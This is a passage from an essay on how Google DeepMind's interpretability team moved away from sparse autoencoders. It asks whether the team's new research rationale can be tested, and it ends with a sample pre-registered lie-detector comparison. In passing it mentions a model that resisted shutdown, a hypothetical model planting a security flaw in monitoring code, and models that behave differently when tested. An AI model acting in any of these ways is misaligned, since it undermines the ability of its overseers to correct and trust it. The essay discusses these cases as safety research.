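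Lakatos's test also applies to the claim that replaced the old one. The team's new claim, that SAEs are good for discovery but not for finding a known concept, fits the earlier results because the team had already seen them. But part of it was later tested. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" but would remain useful in some situations, especially for exploring mysterious failures. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison came months later and turned out as this would suggest, since the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted. The discovery half of the claim has less support, because simple methods have matched SAEs at some kinds of discovery too. The new claim passes in part, because it rules out some results and the part that people have tested most has held up.

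The team also makes the larger claim that pragmatic interpretability, which means working on measurable tasks with the simplest method that works, will do more good than trying to understand whole models. A single project can fail, because the team drops it if they can't find a proxy task to confirm its findings. It is much harder to see how the approach itself could fail. If a proxy task no longer tracks the North Star, the team recommends adjusting it or picking another, which is sensible but also lets a team replace each disappointing task with a new one. The team gives no date or result that would make them return to reverse-engineering.

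The team does list the beliefs that its approach depends on. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and admits that some of its urgency will not persuade someone who is sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is much further away. But it also says it would follow roughly the same approach if it didn't mainly care about AGI going well. The fairer reading of this is that checking your work against measurable tasks is good practice whatever your goal, rather than that safety isn't the real reason for the approach. In that case, the theory of impact has to justify which tasks the team picks, because the method alone can't.

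The team still has the same top-level reason for its work as before December 2025, which is the hope that it will help AGI go well. No result about SAEs could have changed this hope, so we learn nothing from the fact that the team still holds it.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal." To use invented numbers, a 5 percent chance of 100 units of impact and a 50 percent chance of 10 units are both worth 5 units on average. Someone could therefore make this revision after any disappointing result and still rate the field as highly as before. The change in the team's work is better evidence that he changed his mind than the change in how he describes it.

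### Doubts about the new direction

The new priorities suit the people who chose them. Google DeepMind's team asks how interpretability researchers can have the most impact, which assumes that interpretability researchers will do the work. Nanda describes filtering possible projects by whether they matter for AGI, then whether they fit interpretability researchers' skills, then whether anyone can study them on today's models. A team should expect some suspicion if it loses the main reason for its research and then finds that important problems need its existing skills.

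Skills are still a legitimate reason to choose among important problems, and the team has a partial answer. It says that its new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't care what anyone calls it. Its investigation of a model that resisted being shut down didn't use the model's internals. It also tells readers to do something else if a project doesn't draw on interpretability researchers' strengths. It would be more convincing if a team member left for work that needed none of these skills because that work mattered more.

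The new theories of impact are at least more specific. Google DeepMind's companion post to the announcement begins with a "science of misalignment", which would determine why a model took a harmful action. Nanda's example is a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be malicious or just confused, and he thinks people won't respond properly until someone makes a rigorous case for what happened. This theory has a decision-maker, because a developer would act differently depending on the answer.

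The team raises another objection itself: "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" It answers, "Maybe?" It accepts that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but feels good about its real goal, and thinks that goal doesn't require near-complete understanding. Richard Ngo, the critic of the overhang argument, commented that much of the field seemed to have given up and that this wouldn't feel like giving up from the inside. He later said that his wording should have been more careful, and separated three kinds of work:

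- work that tries to persuade politicians and company leaders
- engineering that tries to make models safer
- science that tries to understand something fundamental about intelligence

Ngo thought reverse-engineering had been an attempt at science, and that pragmatic interpretability was meant as engineering but might end up as persuasion. For example, work on stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested could help to fix them, or it could drift into collecting evidence to convince people. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that several kinds of safety engineering could prevent a catastrophe. They disagree about whether such work reliably helps, and neither offered a result that would settle it. But readers can check Ngo's worry about drift in a few years by looking at who has used the team's results.

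A third doubt is whether the team changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. The team replied that it chooses its own work and that outsiders had argued for a similar approach. This shows that people can favor the approach without working for Google, but not why this team came to favor it, since working there could make a good argument easier to accept. The team's stronger evidence is that it published its negative results nine months before it announced the new direction, and those results would justify the change on their own.

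### Looking for a statement that stayed the same

Dan Hendrycks, who had long criticised mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for the announcement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He gave no examples, and another commenter had publicly explained a similar change of direction almost a year earlier. If Hendrycks is right, a statement can also stay the same while the work behind it changes, and the changes we can study come from unusually open teams.

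A critic who wants to show that a programme kept its rationale despite the evidence needs two dated statements of that rationale, one from before a relevant result and one from after. Google DeepMind's own pages are a natural place to look, because the team kept releasing SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a technical post from December 2025, introduces SAEs for every layer of a family of models and notes that the team has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement, describes the release as a way "to accelerate AI safety research." In July 2026 the product page, *Gemma Scope*, compared SAEs to microscopes that help people find the source of problems.

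This example doesn't document an unchanged reason, because a single version of a page can't show that nothing changed, and a description of a tool isn't the team's reason for doing research. The comparison with a microscope also suits the remaining use of sparse autoencoders, which is looking for things nobody expected.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, gave a more clearly dated example when defending his own position. In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, he said that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes, and that they should now change their minds a lot. He said he had never been one of them, and quoted his April 2024 description of his research, in which he wrote that even a poor understanding of a model might be enough for useful safety applications.

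Marks's reason could stay the same because it didn't depend on SAEs finding a model's true concepts. It did depend on SAEs being useful, and he accepted that the evidence on this had moved against him. He had used SAEs to stop a model from relying on gender when it guessed people's jobs from their biographies, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting certain words later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems, though he still believed the general argument. He also quoted private messages, which readers have to take on trust, but he did say which evidence counted against him.

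Hendrycks's view hasn't changed either. He says he left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted it, and he calls the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable." He deserves some credit because his prediction came before the results, though he would deserve more if he had said which success would have changed his mind.

### The sample statement, with a date to stop

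The researcher with the autoencoder can learn something uncomfortable from all this. She wants to detect lies, so she already knows what she is looking for, and that is where SAEs have usually lost to simpler methods. She should expect to lose too, and her theory of impact should tell readers what happens then. She adds:

"On 1 December we will compare our detector with a linear probe trained on the same examples, using 1,000 lies that neither has seen. If our detector does not catch at least 50 more lies than the probe at the same false alarm rate, we will give the probe to the head of deployment and end the autoencoder project. We will keep every version of this statement, with its date. We may replace our reason once, and only with one whose prediction we can test by 1 March."

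If the two methods were equally good and each caught about 80 percent of lies, hers would catch 50 more lies by chance less than once in 100 tries. She needs a clear lead because an autoencoder takes more compute to train than a probe.

The review date is useful only because the comparison will give her an answer by then. If she had promised to review her progress on reconstruction error, she would have reached December with a lower error and no idea whether to continue, as Google DeepMind's team did in 2024. She can replace her reason only once, which keeps her from trying one after another, and the March deadline means the new reason has to predict something she can check by then.

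The head of deployment won't care which method catches the lies. If the probe catches them better and the researcher still wants to keep training autoencoders, she should record that preference as her reason, with the date.
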